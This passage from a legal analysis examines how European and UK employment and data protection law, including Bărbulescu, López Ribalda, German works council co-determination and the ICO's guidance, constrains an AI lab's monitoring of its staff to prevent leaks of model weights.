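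The company then asked Bărbulescu to explain the personal use. He replied that he had used the account only for work. Fifty minutes later the company produced a 45-page transcript of his messages to his brother and fiancée, some of them intimate, and it dismissed him a few weeks later. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. One court reasoned that reading the messages was the only way to check whether his answer was true.

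The human rights court ruled against Romania by 11 votes to 6. It listed six factors that national courts should consider, and these also work well as a checklist for the Dublin scanner.

| Factor | What went wrong in Romania | What the Dublin lab should do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Nobody clearly told Bărbulescu beforehand that the company might read message content | Tell staff before the scanner starts that it reads content, and when a person may see a message |
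| Extent of the intrusion | The company recorded all the messages in real time | Scan only outgoing messages, and let very few analysts see the results |
| Reasons | The courts found no specific aim that justified such strict monitoring | Record actual leaks or attempts, and justify reading content separately from collecting metadata |
| Less intrusive methods | The courts did not properly consider any | Try access logs and upload alerts first, and record why they are not enough |
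| Consequences | The courts ignored how serious dismissal was | Use matches only to investigate leaks, not to police personal use |
| Safeguards | Nobody established when the company first read the messages | Require approval before anyone opens a message, and log it |

A Romanian court had mentioned the risk that employees might disclose trade secrets. The European Court of Human Rights called this and similar risks "theoretical", because nothing suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to any of them. An AI company that cites the value of its model weights to justify reading employees' messages is open to the same criticism if it has no evidence connecting those messages to the risk of a leak.

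The court also distinguished the flow of communications from their content, describing the monitoring of content as "a distinctly more invasive method" that "requires weightier justification". This is the clearest support in European case law for applying a more lenient standard to recording who sent a message than to reading the message itself.

The six dissenting judges doubted that Bărbulescu could reasonably have expected privacy on the facts of his case. The court awarded him €1,365 for legal costs and nothing for lost wages or distress.

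### Covert monitoring of a suspected insider

Prior notice is the first of the *Bărbulescu* factors, but it is not an absolute requirement. In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the use of hidden cameras.

The manager of a supermarket near Barcelona found stock losses of about €82,000 over five months. In June 2009 the manager installed visible cameras at the doors and hidden cameras over the tills. Staff knew only about the visible ones. Within ten days the footage showed employees stealing goods and helping customers to steal. The supermarket dismissed 14 people, five of whom took their case to the European Court of Human Rights and lost.

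The court did not consider the intrusion very serious. The tills were open to the public, the filming stopped once the supermarket had identified those responsible, and only three people, including the union representative, saw the recordings before the employees learned of them. Telling anyone on the staff might have defeated the purpose of the filming, because several employees seemed to be acting together. Even so, only an "overriding requirement" to protect important interests could justify the lack of notice. The court relied on the reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct and the size of the losses, and said that the "slightest suspicion" of wrongdoing would not be enough.

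A lab can apply that reasoning to an engineer in Dublin whose account has opened unreleased weights three nights in a row without a work reason. The access logs give it a reasonable suspicion, and theft of weights would be serious misconduct. Covert monitoring would be defensible if the lab:

- confirms that an open measure, such as removing the engineer's access, would not be enough;
- watches that engineer's account and devices, and not the whole team's;
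- sets an end date of days or a few weeks;
- writes down its reasons and has someone outside the security team approve them;
- uses the results only to investigate the suspected theft.

*López Ribalda* may support less monitoring than some security teams want, because it concerned cameras in a shop, where people expect little privacy. The court noted that expectations of privacy remain high in closed offices. Private messages are more sensitive still. Under the last *Bărbulescu* factor, safeguards should prevent an employer from reading their content unless it has told employees in advance that it might do so.

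The safest approach is for the lab to tell all staff that it may read messages on company systems when it has specific evidence of theft, but not to tell the suspect when it starts reading theirs. Installing a tool hidden from all staff would be much riskier. Ireland's Data Protection Act allows a company to restrict people's rights to notice and to access their data where necessary and proportionate to investigate a crime or pursue a legal claim. Under the Irish authority's guidance on cameras, however, covert surveillance is exceptional and should involve the police, or at least an intention to involve them. Courts decide separately whether to admit evidence obtained in breach of these rules.

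### Article 88 and national employment rules

Article 88 of the GDPR allows EU member states to adopt "more specific rules" on employees' data, by law or through collective agreements. These rules must include safeguards for employees' dignity and rights, with particular attention to monitoring at work and to sharing data within a corporate group. Ireland has no detailed statute on employee data, so the lab's Dublin office can work mainly from the GDPR itself.

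Monitoring employees in France and Germany requires more care. The French Labor Code prohibits collecting information about employees through systems they have not been told about. But French courts presume that messages on company equipment are work-related unless the employee has clearly marked them as personal, as the French government explained to the court in *Bărbulescu*. An analyst in Paris therefore has more freedom to open an ordinary work email than a folder labeled "private".

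The EU Court of Justice cast doubt on Germany's main national rule in *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer beim Hessischen Kultusministerium* (C-34/21, 2023). The case arose from the live streaming of school lessons in Hesse during the pandemic. The state had not asked for teachers' consent, relying instead on a law that allowed it to process employees' data where necessary for the employment relationship. The court held that a "more specific rule" must add something to the GDPR's general rules and contain the safeguards that Article 88 requires. Unless it has another basis in the GDPR, a national rule that does not meet these requirements cannot be applied, and the GDPR applies directly.

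Section 26 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act contains a very similar general clause, so a Munich office should not rely on that clause alone. A separate sentence in the same section, on detecting crimes, requires documented facts that give rise to a suspicion and a measure proportionate to that suspicion. This sentence adds specific requirements and may well remain valid. A careful employer would follow it even if it does not, since it closely resembles the approach in *López Ribalda*.

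The second ruling, *MK v K GmbH* (C-65/23), concerned agreements between an employer and its works council. A German company was testing Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, and transferred employees' data to its parent company's server in the United States. An agreement with the works council allowed the company to send a short list of details, such as names, start dates and work telephone numbers. The chair of the works council complained that the company had also sent salary details, private contact information, tax numbers and marital status, and argued that dummy data would have been enough for a test.

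The German courts asked the CJEU whether such an agreement could justify processing that the GDPR would otherwise prohibit, and how closely judges should examine it. The CJEU answered that the agreement must satisfy the GDPR's ordinary principles, including necessity, and that courts may review it in full. It accepted that employers and works councils know their workplace well, but held that they may not compromise on necessity for economic or practical reasons. CMS's *European Court of Justice* reports that German labor courts had largely allowed them some leeway on this. In May 2025, Germany's Federal Labor Court awarded the works council chair €200 for losing control over the extra data.

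A works council's approval of a message scanner at a Munich lab therefore does not make the scanner lawful under the GDPR. The lab still has to show why it needs to read the messages, and any engineer can ask a court to review that justification. SKW Schwarz's *CJEU ruling on works agreements* (2025) adds that international groups must adapt their existing group-wide rules where a German subsidiary has a works council.

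### What authorities have fined

The maximum fine under the GDPR is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Fines in employment cases have varied widely, and the largest went to companies that recorded ordinary employees in great detail over a long time.

In October 2020 the Hamburg authority fined the clothing retailer H&M €35.3 million over a service center in Nuremberg. Since at least 2014, managers there had held "welcome back" talks with staff after holidays and sick leave and recorded their symptoms and diagnoses. They also noted family problems and religious beliefs from casual conversations. Up to 50 managers could read some of the notes, and the company used them in employment decisions. The practice became public because a configuration error in 2019 opened the files to the whole company for several hours. H&M broke the law without using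 surveillance software, and a security team that keeps informal notes on engineers' debts, marriages or moods could build a similar file.

In January 2024, the CNIL announced a €32 million fine against Amazon France Logistique, partly over its use of data from scanners that recorded each task warehouse workers did. The CNIL objected to three indicators. One flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the last one, and the other two recorded interruptions of one to ten minutes and of ten minutes or more. It also objected to the company keeping all the data and the resulting statistics for 31 days. The fine covered some video surveillance failings too. Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which reportedly cut the fine to €15 million in December 2025.

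In the case closest to screen monitoring at an AI lab, the CNIL fined a real estate company €40,000 in December 2024. The company's software took regular screenshots of some employees' computers and counted those employees as inactive if they did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes. The company also filmed staff continuously, with sound. The CNIL found that the screenshots could capture private messages and passwords, and that the company had not written an impact assessment. The fine reflected the company's small size, so an AI lab, as a much larger employer, could expect a higher one.

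In 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined a company called Selectra €80,000 after a complaint by a former sales agent. Selectra had backed up the agent's mailbox, kept the contents for up to three years after the relationship ended, and used them in a lawsuit over trade secrets. The authority held that a company may process messages to defend its rights in an actual dispute, but may not store everyone's mail in case a dispute arises. This is directly relevant to a lab that wants to archive Slack permanently for future leak investigations. In April 2025 the authority fined the regional government of Lombardy €50,000, in part for keeping email metadata for 90 days and web browsing records for a year without the required safeguards.

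In September 2025 the CNIL fined La Samaritaine, a Paris department store, €100,000 for hiding cameras in its stockrooms. The cameras looked like smoke detectors and recorded sound. The store had suffered thefts, as had the supermarket in *López Ribalda*, and the CNIL accepted that hidden cameras can be lawful in exceptional circumstances. But the store had prepared much less well than the supermarket. It had not analyzed beforehand whether the cameras were justified, had not documented that they were temporary, and had told its own data protection officer only afterwards.

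### Whether proportionality leaves weights exposed

Security specialists have a serious objection to this law. The Spanish supermarket could absorb five months of losses while its suspicions grew, but a lab cannot undo even one theft of its weights. If the lab must wait for reasonable suspicion before reading messages, it may discover a theft only after the weights are gone. Detailed notices may also help a careful insider avoid detection.

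The first part of the objection applies much less to access logs than to message content. A lab does not need to suspect anyone before it records who opens the weights, because the record is about the asset and reveals little about the person's private life. It can log access continuously for every employee who has it and set alerts for unusual copying. It can also block transfers, which protects the weights better than detecting them afterward. Under the GDPR's recitals, network and information security is a legitimate interest, to the extent that the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Reading staff chats would add little protection against theft, since a person can steal weights without writing about it, and a large model's weights are big enough that moving them would show up in network records.

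The objection is stronger for secrets that fit in a sentence. An engineer can retype a training method into a personal phone or simply remember it, and the access log will show only that the engineer opened a document as usual. Scanning or screen capture might catch some of these leaks. The law does not rule out such monitoring, since a grave and well-documented danger counts in the lab's favor when its interests are weighed against those of its employees. That danger might justify capturing the windows that display the most sensitive research on the screens of the few people who work with it, but it would be a poor reason to record the recruiters and accountants in Dublin. No European court or authority is known to have decided how much extra intrusion the risks of advanced AI can justify.

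A lab that keeps access logs for ten years, or uses them to work out when employees go to lunch, can also fail the test, as Amazon did. If software combines the logs into a risk score, separate GDPR and AI Act rules on automated decisions may apply.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part that postpones some AI Act deadlines has been in force since July 2026, but the data protection part, which would amend the GDPR, is still under negotiation, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*. On October 21, 2026, the member states agreed on their position, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. They must then negotiate a common text.

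The proposal that matters most to monitored employees would limit their right to a copy of their data. Under the Commission's text, an employer could resist a request by arguing that the employee wanted the data for something other than data protection, such as evidence for an employment dispute. An engineer dismissed by a lab over an alleged leak would often want the data for that reason.

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that tested the proposal against four past cases. In one, six Uber drivers had used access requests to find out how the company's systems affected their work, and an Amsterdam court upheld their claims in 2023. The researchers concluded that drivers would find it harder to get the same result under the new rules. The institute represents a trade union point of view, and the study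 can only estimate how courts would apply a text that may still change. But an access request is usually the only way for employees to find out what an insider-risk program has recorded about them.

A second proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data, which could have helped monitoring vendors that receive activity logs with codes in place of names. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states rejected this proposal and want to keep the current definition.

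They do support a new article confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interests when they develop or operate AI systems. Critics, including Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, see the overall position as weakening data protection. The new article would probably change little for a lab that uses an AI model to scan messages in Dublin, because the lab already relies on legitimate interests and would still have to show that reading the messages is necessary.

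## Works councils and the power to block monitoring systems

A lab that complies with the GDPR may still not be allowed to switch on a monitoring system, because several European countries also require it to get the agreement of its employees' representatives, or at least consult them first. These representatives usually sit on a works council, a body that employees elect and that has legal rights to information, consultation or consent. Unlike a union, which represents its members, a works council represents everyone at the workplace except senior executives.

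Of the lab's seven offices, employees have the most power in Munich. German works councils have a right of co-determination over monitoring technology, so the employer needs the council's agreement, or a ruling that replaces it, before acting.

### Who can elect a works council

Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (2001) allows a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent employees who can vote, three of whom must also be eligible to stand for election. Candidates normally need six months' service, but this doesn't apply in a workplace less than six months old. A workplace with 5 to 20 voters elects one representative, and a workplace with 51 to 100 elects five.

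No authority creates a works council if the employees do nothing. Three employees, or a union with members in the workplace, can call a meeting to choose an electoral board. If the meeting doesn't produce a board, a labor court can appoint one. In an office with up to 100 voters, the election takes place one week after the meeting.

Works council rights apply only where staff have elected a council. In a Munich office without one, the employer can introduce a monitoring system without negotiating, although the GDPR still applies. A council elected later can demand negotiations about the system's continued use.

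The Act excludes executive staff, such as people who can hire and dismiss employees on their own authority. High pay alone does not put a researcher in this group, but in doubtful cases a salary of more than three times a national reference figure can count as a sign of executive status. Many AI researchers probably earn that much.

A lab might also argue that its Munich office has no local management and so cannot have its own council. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* describes several regional rulings on this point. In March 2025, for example, the Cologne Regional Labor Court held that a delivery area without a management body could not elect a council, because instructions from an app did not count as local management. A research office whose site head makes decisions about staff is different, even if its security team is in California.

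It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI has a works council in Munich, or what such a council may have negotiated. Both companies announced their Munich offices only in 2025. An agreement could exist without outsiders knowing, since German law requires the employer to display it at the workplace but not to publish it.

### What counts as a monitoring system

Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act covers "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees." Germany's Federal Labor Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) has long read "designed" to include any system objectively suited to collecting information about employees' behavior or performance, whatever the employer's purpose. Such a system needs the council's agreement.

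This test covers ordinary office software. In the Federal Labor Court's *1 ABR 20/21* (2022), a company wanted to introduce Microsoft's Office 365 at all its sites. Both sides accepted that the company could use the data to check on staff. An administrator could see, for instance, when each user had been online. The court held that co-determination applied. A Munich lab would therefore need an agreement to use Slack, even if nobody planned to search it for leaks.

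A system can require the works council's agreement even if it stores nothing. In the Federal Labor Court's *1 ABR 16/23* (2024), a clothing retailer had given shop staff wireless headsets. Supervisors could listen to everything staff said over them, but the system could not record speech. The court found that the possibility of being overheard at any time put constant pressure on employees, so the headsets required agreement.

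The same ruling also limits the right. The court held that records of when each headset connected were not monitoring on their own, because the company could not link them to individuals. The retailer's IT department in Dublin could see the connections, but staff picked up a different headset each day and nobody recorded who had which one. An AI lab cannot easily use this argument, because its access logs must identify accounts to be of much use in finding a thief.

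A works council's right to block monitoring also depends on whether the data describes employees' behavior. In the Federal Labor Court's *1 ABR 32/16* (2017), an employer used software to compare its employees' names with EU terrorism sanctions lists every month. The court held that the council had no right of co-determination because a match revealed nothing about what the employee had done. A lab could check its Munich staff against the same lists without the council's agreement, but a record of which files they opened describes behavior, so the council's right would apply.

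All seven of the lab's data streams therefore need the works council's agreement if software records them and links them to individuals. This includes access logs for model weights, although agreement on these should be easier to reach because they are not very intrusive. A setting that blocks USB sticks without recording who tried to use one would generally not be a monitoring system.

The council's right of co-determination does not apply where legislation already prescribes the measure and leaves the employer no real choice. The AI Act's general duty of cybersecurity does not go that far, so it would not remove the council's say over how the lab monitors staff. American law does not override the right either. In 2008 the Federal Labor Court rejected the argument that US stock-market rules displaced co-determination over a code of conduct at Honeywell's German business.

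### Negotiation, conciliation and injunctions

The employer must first give the council full information in good time, including any documents it requests. If the council has to assess an AI system, the Act treats an outside expert as necessary, but the council and employer must still agree on the details of the appointment. A council in Munich could therefore bring in a specialist to examine software that scores engineers for risk.

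A security team may hesitate to explain its detection methods to colleagues it also monitors. The Act requires council members and their experts to keep business secrets confidential if the employer has expressly identified those secrets as confidential. Because of this duty, the lab cannot simply refuse to explain the system, although some risk of a leak remains.

If the employer and the works council agree, they sign a works agreement, which binds the employer and applies directly to employees. If they do not, either side can take the dispute to a conciliation board. The board has equal numbers of members from each side and a neutral chair, whom a labor court appoints if the sides cannot agree on one. If the first vote is tied, the members resume their discussion, and the chair votes in the second round.

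The board's decision replaces the missing agreement, so a German works council can refuse the lab's proposal but cannot stop the board from imposing a version of it. The employer pays for the board, and either side has two weeks to challenge the decision in court for exceeding the board's discretion.

Negotiations over IT systems "typically take months," according to GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025). Conciliation takes longer, and litigation can take years. In one dispute at an insurance company, a conciliation board issued its decision in June 2012 and the Federal Labor Court struck it down in April 2017.

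If an employer starts monitoring without an agreement or a conciliation board decision, the works council can ask a labor court to prohibit the system until there is one. In urgent cases, it can seek a temporary order. Fines for breaching such an order can reach €10,000 per violation, but having to switch off the system would matter more to a large AI company. Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) warns that measures introduced without the required consent are ineffective. An engineer could therefore refuse an instruction to install the monitoring software.

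In *1 ABR 31/19* (2021), the Federal Labor Court held that a works council can demand that an employer end an unlawful situation, but not that it reverse the consequences. If a lab has already collected six months of logs, an engineer may have a stronger claim under the GDPR to have them deleted than the council has under labor law.

Negotiating with the wrong council also causes problems. In the headset and Office 365 cases, the local council lost because the right belonged to the company's central works council, which represents several sites. The central council held the right because the employer managed the system centrally and the rules had to be the same at every site. A lab with only a Munich office would deal with the local council. If it opened a Berlin office with its own council and ran one system for both offices, it would probably have to negotiate with a central council.

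Co-determination still applies in urgent cases, except in extreme emergencies such as a fire. A lab that discovers a suspicious download on a Friday night cannot count on that exception. The lab is safer if it has already agreed with the council on an emergency procedure that lets the security team act immediately and inform the council the next working day.

### What a works agreement fixes

The insurance dispute is a detailed example because the Federal Labor Court's ruling, *1 ABR 46/15* (2017), quotes much of the agreement that the board had imposed. The company wanted statistics on how much work its claims handlers were doing. The table compares the agreement's terms with ones that a council in Munich might accept for a tool that monitors access to model weights.

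| Subject | The insurer's agreement | Possible terms in Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Finding and correcting uneven workloads | Detecting unauthorized copying of weights and listed secret documents |
| Data fields | A closed list of figures, including calls answered and overdue tasks | Account, file, action, time and destination, but no message text |
| When individual results appear | When a figure differs from the group average by a set margin, such as 20% for calls answered | When a defined alert occurs; until then, analysts see a code instead of a name |
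| Who may look | The employee and the team leader, with no names in reports to higher managers | Two people together, such as a security analyst and the data protection officer |
| Retention | Managers' access ends after 12 or 26 weeks, with deletion within 400 days | Six months, or longer for an open investigation |
| Use in managing performance | Allowed as a basis for discussions with the employee | Prohibited |

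The court struck down the insurer's agreement despite its limits on who could access the data and how long it was kept. The software recorded nearly every step of the claims handlers' work for as long as they worked there, and it compared them with their colleagues every week. The court found that this put them under constant pressure to avoid standing out. They could not tell in advance when they would stand out, because the thresholds moved with the group's average. The court suggested that a temporary survey of offices with a specific productivity problem would have been less intrusive.

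This reasoning is a problem for risk scores, which also flag people whose behavior is unusual for them or their colleagues. The lab could answer that preventing the theft of model weights matters more than balancing workloads, and that logging access to a few files captures much less of an engineer's day. This argument is stronger for access logs than for keystrokes and screen images. Even if the works council signed an agreement, the monitoring could still be unlawful, as the EU court's Workday ruling also showed.

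Published model agreements usually put the technical details in annexes. FORBA's *Betriebsvereinbarung zu Microsoft 365* (2022), an Austrian model, uses annexes to set out the purposes for which each component may process personal data. Specifying these purposes matters for security suites because they often have more functions than a buyer needs. A brochure from the Austrian union GPA describes Microsoft's Purview and Sentinel as security "or surveillance" software. The settings largely determine which description fits, so a lab's agreement should list the functions it will use and require new talks before it turns on others.

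vbw's *Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), a model from a Bavarian employers' association, adopts the AI Act's broad definition of an AI system. Software that learns each engineer's normal behavior would probably fall within it. Labs that use AI for detection may therefore need to follow a general AI agreement as well as one on security monitoring.

The ban on using monitoring data to assess performance needs careful wording. Unions often ask for a broader ban that also covers monitoring behavior, as in *We must rule out performance and behavioral monitoring*, an interview published by the German metalworkers' union IG Metall. Opening a file is behavior, so a lab that signed a complete ban on monitoring behavior could not lawfully run an insider-risk program in Munich. It would need an exception for defined security alerts, with a clear statement that managers may not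 use the data to assess how long or how fast people work.

### German rulings on AI tools

In the best-known German decision on generative AI, the Hamburg Labor Court in January 2024 refused a works council's request for a temporary injunction prohibiting the use of ChatGPT and similar tools. The employer, a global medical technology manufacturer, had let employees use ChatGPT voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense, and had published guidelines for doing so (Fingerle and Schubert 2024).

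According to Bird & Bird, the court saw no risk that the employer would use ChatGPT for surveillance, because employees used it voluntarily and only through a browser. ChatGPT's provider might record what they typed, but the employer had no access to their private accounts. Loschelder's *Keine Mitbestimmung bei Guidelines für den Einsatz von ChatGPT* (2024) accordingly describes the ruling as applying where an employer provides no AI infrastructure of its own.

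At AI labs, by contrast, staff typically use company accounts on the company's own models, and the company can log their prompts. Under the Federal Labor Court's test, that ability is enough to bring the system under section 87(1) no. 6. Even an employers' association, Südwesttextil, advises in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025) that the provision covers any AI system that could theoretically monitor staff.

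A later ruling by the Hesse Regional Labor Court helps employers on a different point. According to GÖRG, the court held that data protection is not itself a subject of co-determination, though employers and councils usually argue about it. A council can still negotiate over who sees the logs and what they may use them for, since those terms determine how the monitoring works. But the ruling gives a lab in Munich a stronger argument for keeping purely data protection questions, such as the wording of its privacy notice, out of the negotiations.

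### Rights in other European countries

In other countries, employees' representatives have anything from an absolute veto over monitoring to very little power to block it. The lab has no office in Austria, the Netherlands or Italy, but their rules would affect its plans if it expanded there.

| Country | What the employer needs for a monitoring system | What happens if the representatives refuse |
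|---|---|---|
| Austria | Works council consent if the system affects human dignity | The employer may not use the system, and no board can replace the consent |
| Netherlands | Works council consent under article 27 of the Works Councils Act | The employer can ask a court for permission |
| Germany | Works council agreement | A conciliation board can impose terms |
| Italy | An agreement with union representatives under article 4 of the Workers' Statute | The labor inspectorate can authorize the system |
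| France | Prior consultation of the works council | The employer may go ahead once the consultation ends |
| Ireland | Usually nothing, unless employees have set up consultation arrangements | The employer may go ahead |

In Austria, an employer needs a works council's agreement to use a monitoring system that "affects human dignity." Eurofound's *Austria* (2023), from the EU agency that studies working conditions, confirms that using such a system without an agreement is unlawful. Continuous screen capture very likely affects human dignity, while a narrow access log may not. Austria is also an exception to the rule that employees without a works council have no say, because their employer needs each employee's individual consent to a system that affects human dignity.

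Dutch law requires companies with at least 50 employees to have a works council. The company needs the council's consent for any system intended or suitable for observing staff, a rule about as broad as Germany's. A court can override a refusal if it was unreasonable or if the company has compelling reasons for its plan.

Italy gives the main role to unions rather than works councils. An employer may install equipment capable of monitoring staff only for certain purposes, such as protecting company property. It doesn't need union agreement for the tools employees use to do their jobs or for devices that record access and attendance. A laptop may qualify as a work tool, but monitoring software that an engineer doesn't need for work probably doesn't.

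France matters more to the lab because the lab has an office in Paris. In companies with at least 50 employees, management must consult the works council, called the CSE, before deciding to introduce a means of monitoring employees' activity. The CSE has no veto, but courts can stop a company that skips the consultation.

The main recent example is a February 2025 ruling by a court in Nanterre, near Paris. A company was testing several AI applications, and its CSE had repeatedly asked to be consulted, but the company opened a consultation only after the CSE went to court (Semaine sociale Lamy, 2025). The company argued that the applications were still in a pilot phase. The court found that some had been in use for months, which went beyond a simple experiment, and suspended them until the consultation was over. In July 2025 a court in Créteil issued a similar order against a press group using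 generative AI, according to CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*.

The journalists' union SNJ reported, apparently about the same case, that the publisher Infopro Digital had to switch off its generative AI tools or pay €1,000 per day of violation. Some companies now stop before a court orders them to. CS Group France, for example, suspended the rollout of two programs while it waited for a decision by the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre (2026).

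French courts do not require consultation for every AI product. In February 2026 a Paris court ruled that one company did not have to consult its CSE about Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant, as reported in CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important*. That ruling is little help to an insider-risk program, because the duty to consult about monitoring is separate. Consultation would probably cause a much shorter delay in Paris than in Munich. Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation* puts it at one month, or two if the CSE appoints an expert.

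The lab has the fewest obligations in Dublin. Irish law does not require works councils, but in companies with at least 50 employees, a large enough share of the staff, normally 10%, can ask for an arrangement under which management informs and consults them about some major changes. The resulting body has no veto. The lab may still have to seek employees' views for its GDPR impact assessment.

### The dispute over delay

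German employers have complained for years that co-determination covers too much and takes too long. The law firm Luther argues that some works councils obstruct software projects and exercise their rights for their own sake. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asked parliament to limit section 87(1) no. 6 to cases where an employer actually uses data to monitor behavior or performance. Under that proposal, a company could introduce Office 365 without an agreement if it never looked at the usage data.

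The proposal would help labs with their ordinary software but not with their insider-risk programs. Those programs are meant to monitor behavior, so they would need the council's agreement under both the current law and the proposed one.

Unions want more co-determination over AI. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), from the German trade union confederation DGB, says that companies often introduce AI badly and calls for clear new rules. At a union-side conference in February 2026, Kuttner proposed mandatory stages for introducing AI, from a demonstration through a trial and a pilot to full rollout (*Künstliche Intelligenz, die Herausforderungen sind jetzt!*, 2026). Companies can introduce software in stages without a legal fight at every step. Under one agreement described by the union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a company introduced Office 365 gradually, testing some modules with a small group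 while the works council followed the process.

The employers' complaint has some merit for an AI lab, because a thief could copy model weights during months of negotiation and the council would bear none of the loss. The unions' best reply is that monitoring systems are hard to remove once a company relies on them, and that employees have little influence after the contracts are signed and data collection has begun.

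A lab can reduce the risk before reaching a complete agreement. In Munich, it could immediately restrict who has access to the weights and block transfers to unmanaged devices, provided the blocking tool does not record individual attempts. It could then seek a short interim agreement on access logs and leave message scanning and risk scores for the longer negotiation.

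## The United Kingdom and Switzerland

Employee representatives in London and Zurich have much less power over monitoring than a German works council. In the United Kingdom, the legality of monitoring depends mostly on whether it is proportionate. Switzerland prohibits systems meant to monitor employees' behavior, even if the employer announces them.

### The UK guidance on monitoring workers

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so a London lab faces much the same principles and legitimate-interests test as a Dublin one. In October 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, published guidance on applying these rules to monitoring. The guidance replaced part of a 2011 code, according to the ICO's *Monitoring at work impact assessment* (2023). It is the best indication of how the ICO would judge an employer, though it is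 not law.

As in the EU, high-risk monitoring requires an impact assessment. The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* gives keystroke monitoring and processing workers' biometric data as examples of such monitoring. The ICO also recommends an assessment for other monitoring. An employer should ask workers or their representatives for their views during planning, or record why it did not.

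Several of the ICO's examples concern employers that chose a more intrusive tool than they needed. In one, an employer finds that a few remote workers started later than they claimed, so it gives senior managers automatic webcam images of staff. The ICO considers this likely to be unlawful because login times would have shown when staff started work. The ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* gives an example closer to a leak investigation. A recruitment agency suspects workers of passing commercial secrets to a competitor, so it uses itemized call records to narrow down the suspects before monitoring anyone further. A lab could use access logs and message metadata in the same way before it opens any messages.

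The ICO says an employer cannot use a ban on personal calls to justify monitoring if it overlooks a limited number of those calls in practice. The same reasoning would apply to a lab that bans personal email on work laptops but lets researchers check it every day.

As under the GDPR, an employer that scans all email also needs a legal condition for the sensitive data the scan may capture. UK law has one for preventing or detecting unlawful acts, but the employer must show a substantial public interest. A lab could argue this much more easily for the theft of model weights than for a leaked launch date.

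The ICO accepts covert monitoring only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct where telling workers would prejudice the investigation. Senior management should authorize it after an impact assessment, and it should be as brief as possible. In most cases it should not capture communications that workers would reasonably expect to be private, such as personal emails. The employer should destroy information unrelated to the investigation unless it reveals something that no employer could reasonably ignore.

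### Intercepting messages on a company system

Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, interception includes access to messages stored in a system after delivery, so a lab in London cannot rely on the distinction between stored and moving messages that decided *Konop* in the United States. A company that controls its own private system does not commit a crime by intercepting messages on it, but the sender or recipient can sue if the company lacked lawful authority.

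Regulations made under the Act, *The Investigatory Powers (Interception by Businesses etc. for Monitoring and Record-keeping Purposes)* (2018), supply that authority for listed purposes. They took effect on June 27, 2018 and largely mirror rules from 2000, according to Brightmine's *New legislation to allow organisations to monitor use of IT systems*. The purposes most relevant to an insider-risk program are:

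- preventing or detecting crime;
- investigating or detecting unauthorized use of the company's system or any other telecommunication system;
- keeping the system working effectively;
- establishing facts, or checking compliance with certain rules and standards, within the narrower limits of an EU directive on electronic communications.

The list also includes national security, but only for interception by or on behalf of certain officials, such as the heads of the intelligence agencies. A lab cannot use this purpose on its own initiative, even if its model weights matter to the government.

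The company must also make "all reasonable efforts" to tell everyone who may use the system that it may intercept their communications. It does not need their consent, so the rule is easier to satisfy than California's. The company may intercept communications only to monitor or record those relevant to the business. It may look at a message to check whether it is relevant, much as the supervisor in *Watkins* could listen to a call long enough to recognize it as personal.

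A lab that satisfies these regulations still has to justify reading the messages under data protection law.

### What the 2025 Act changed

The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on June 19, 2025, and all its data protection provisions are now in force. Several of its general changes affect employers, but it has no specific rules on workplace monitoring and does not require employers to consult staff.

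The most useful one for a security team is a new legal basis called "recognised legitimate interests". It covers processing that is necessary to detect, investigate or prevent crime, and the employer does not have to weigh its interest against the employee's rights. The employer must still show that the processing is necessary.

Whether a lab can use this basis depends on what it suspects. English law has no general offense of stealing trade secrets, but it criminalizes unauthorized access to a computer and, in some circumstances, obtaining trade secrets for a foreign power. Investigating an engineer who breaks into a restricted store of weights fits the new basis well. An engineer who tells a reporter about a product launch may have broken a contract without committing a crime, so the lab would have to use ordinary legitimate interests and do the balancing. The Act also names network and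 information security, already mentioned in the GDPR's recitals, as an ordinary legitimate interest.

The Act also expressly lets an employer limit its search for an employee's data to what is reasonable and proportionate. It requires employers to give people a way to complain about the use of their data and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. It relaxed the rules on decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but requires safeguards for the people affected.

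### The Serco Leisure order

The ICO's best-known action on workplace biometrics came in February 2024, when it ordered Serco Leisure and several related organizations to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scanning to record attendance for payroll. They had processed the biometric data of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centers.

Serco argued that staff could misuse paper sign-in sheets and identity cards. The ICO found that the company had not shown why these alternatives, or electronic fobs, would be inadequate. Serco had not proactively offered employees another way to clock in, and the ICO concluded that the imbalance of power made employees unlikely to feel able to refuse. The ICO gave the organizations three months to destroy any biometric data they had no legal duty to keep, but did not fine them.

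A fingerprint reader on a server-room door is easier to justify than one on a time clock, since a thief could use a colleague's badge. But the lab would need to explain why a badge and a PIN are not enough. In one example in its guidance, the ICO accepts biometric sign-in to work devices where the employer has shown that it is necessary and proportionate, and workers can choose a PIN without disadvantage. A lab that applied the same approach to its door would have to accept that some engineers will choose the PIN.

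### The 2026 consultation

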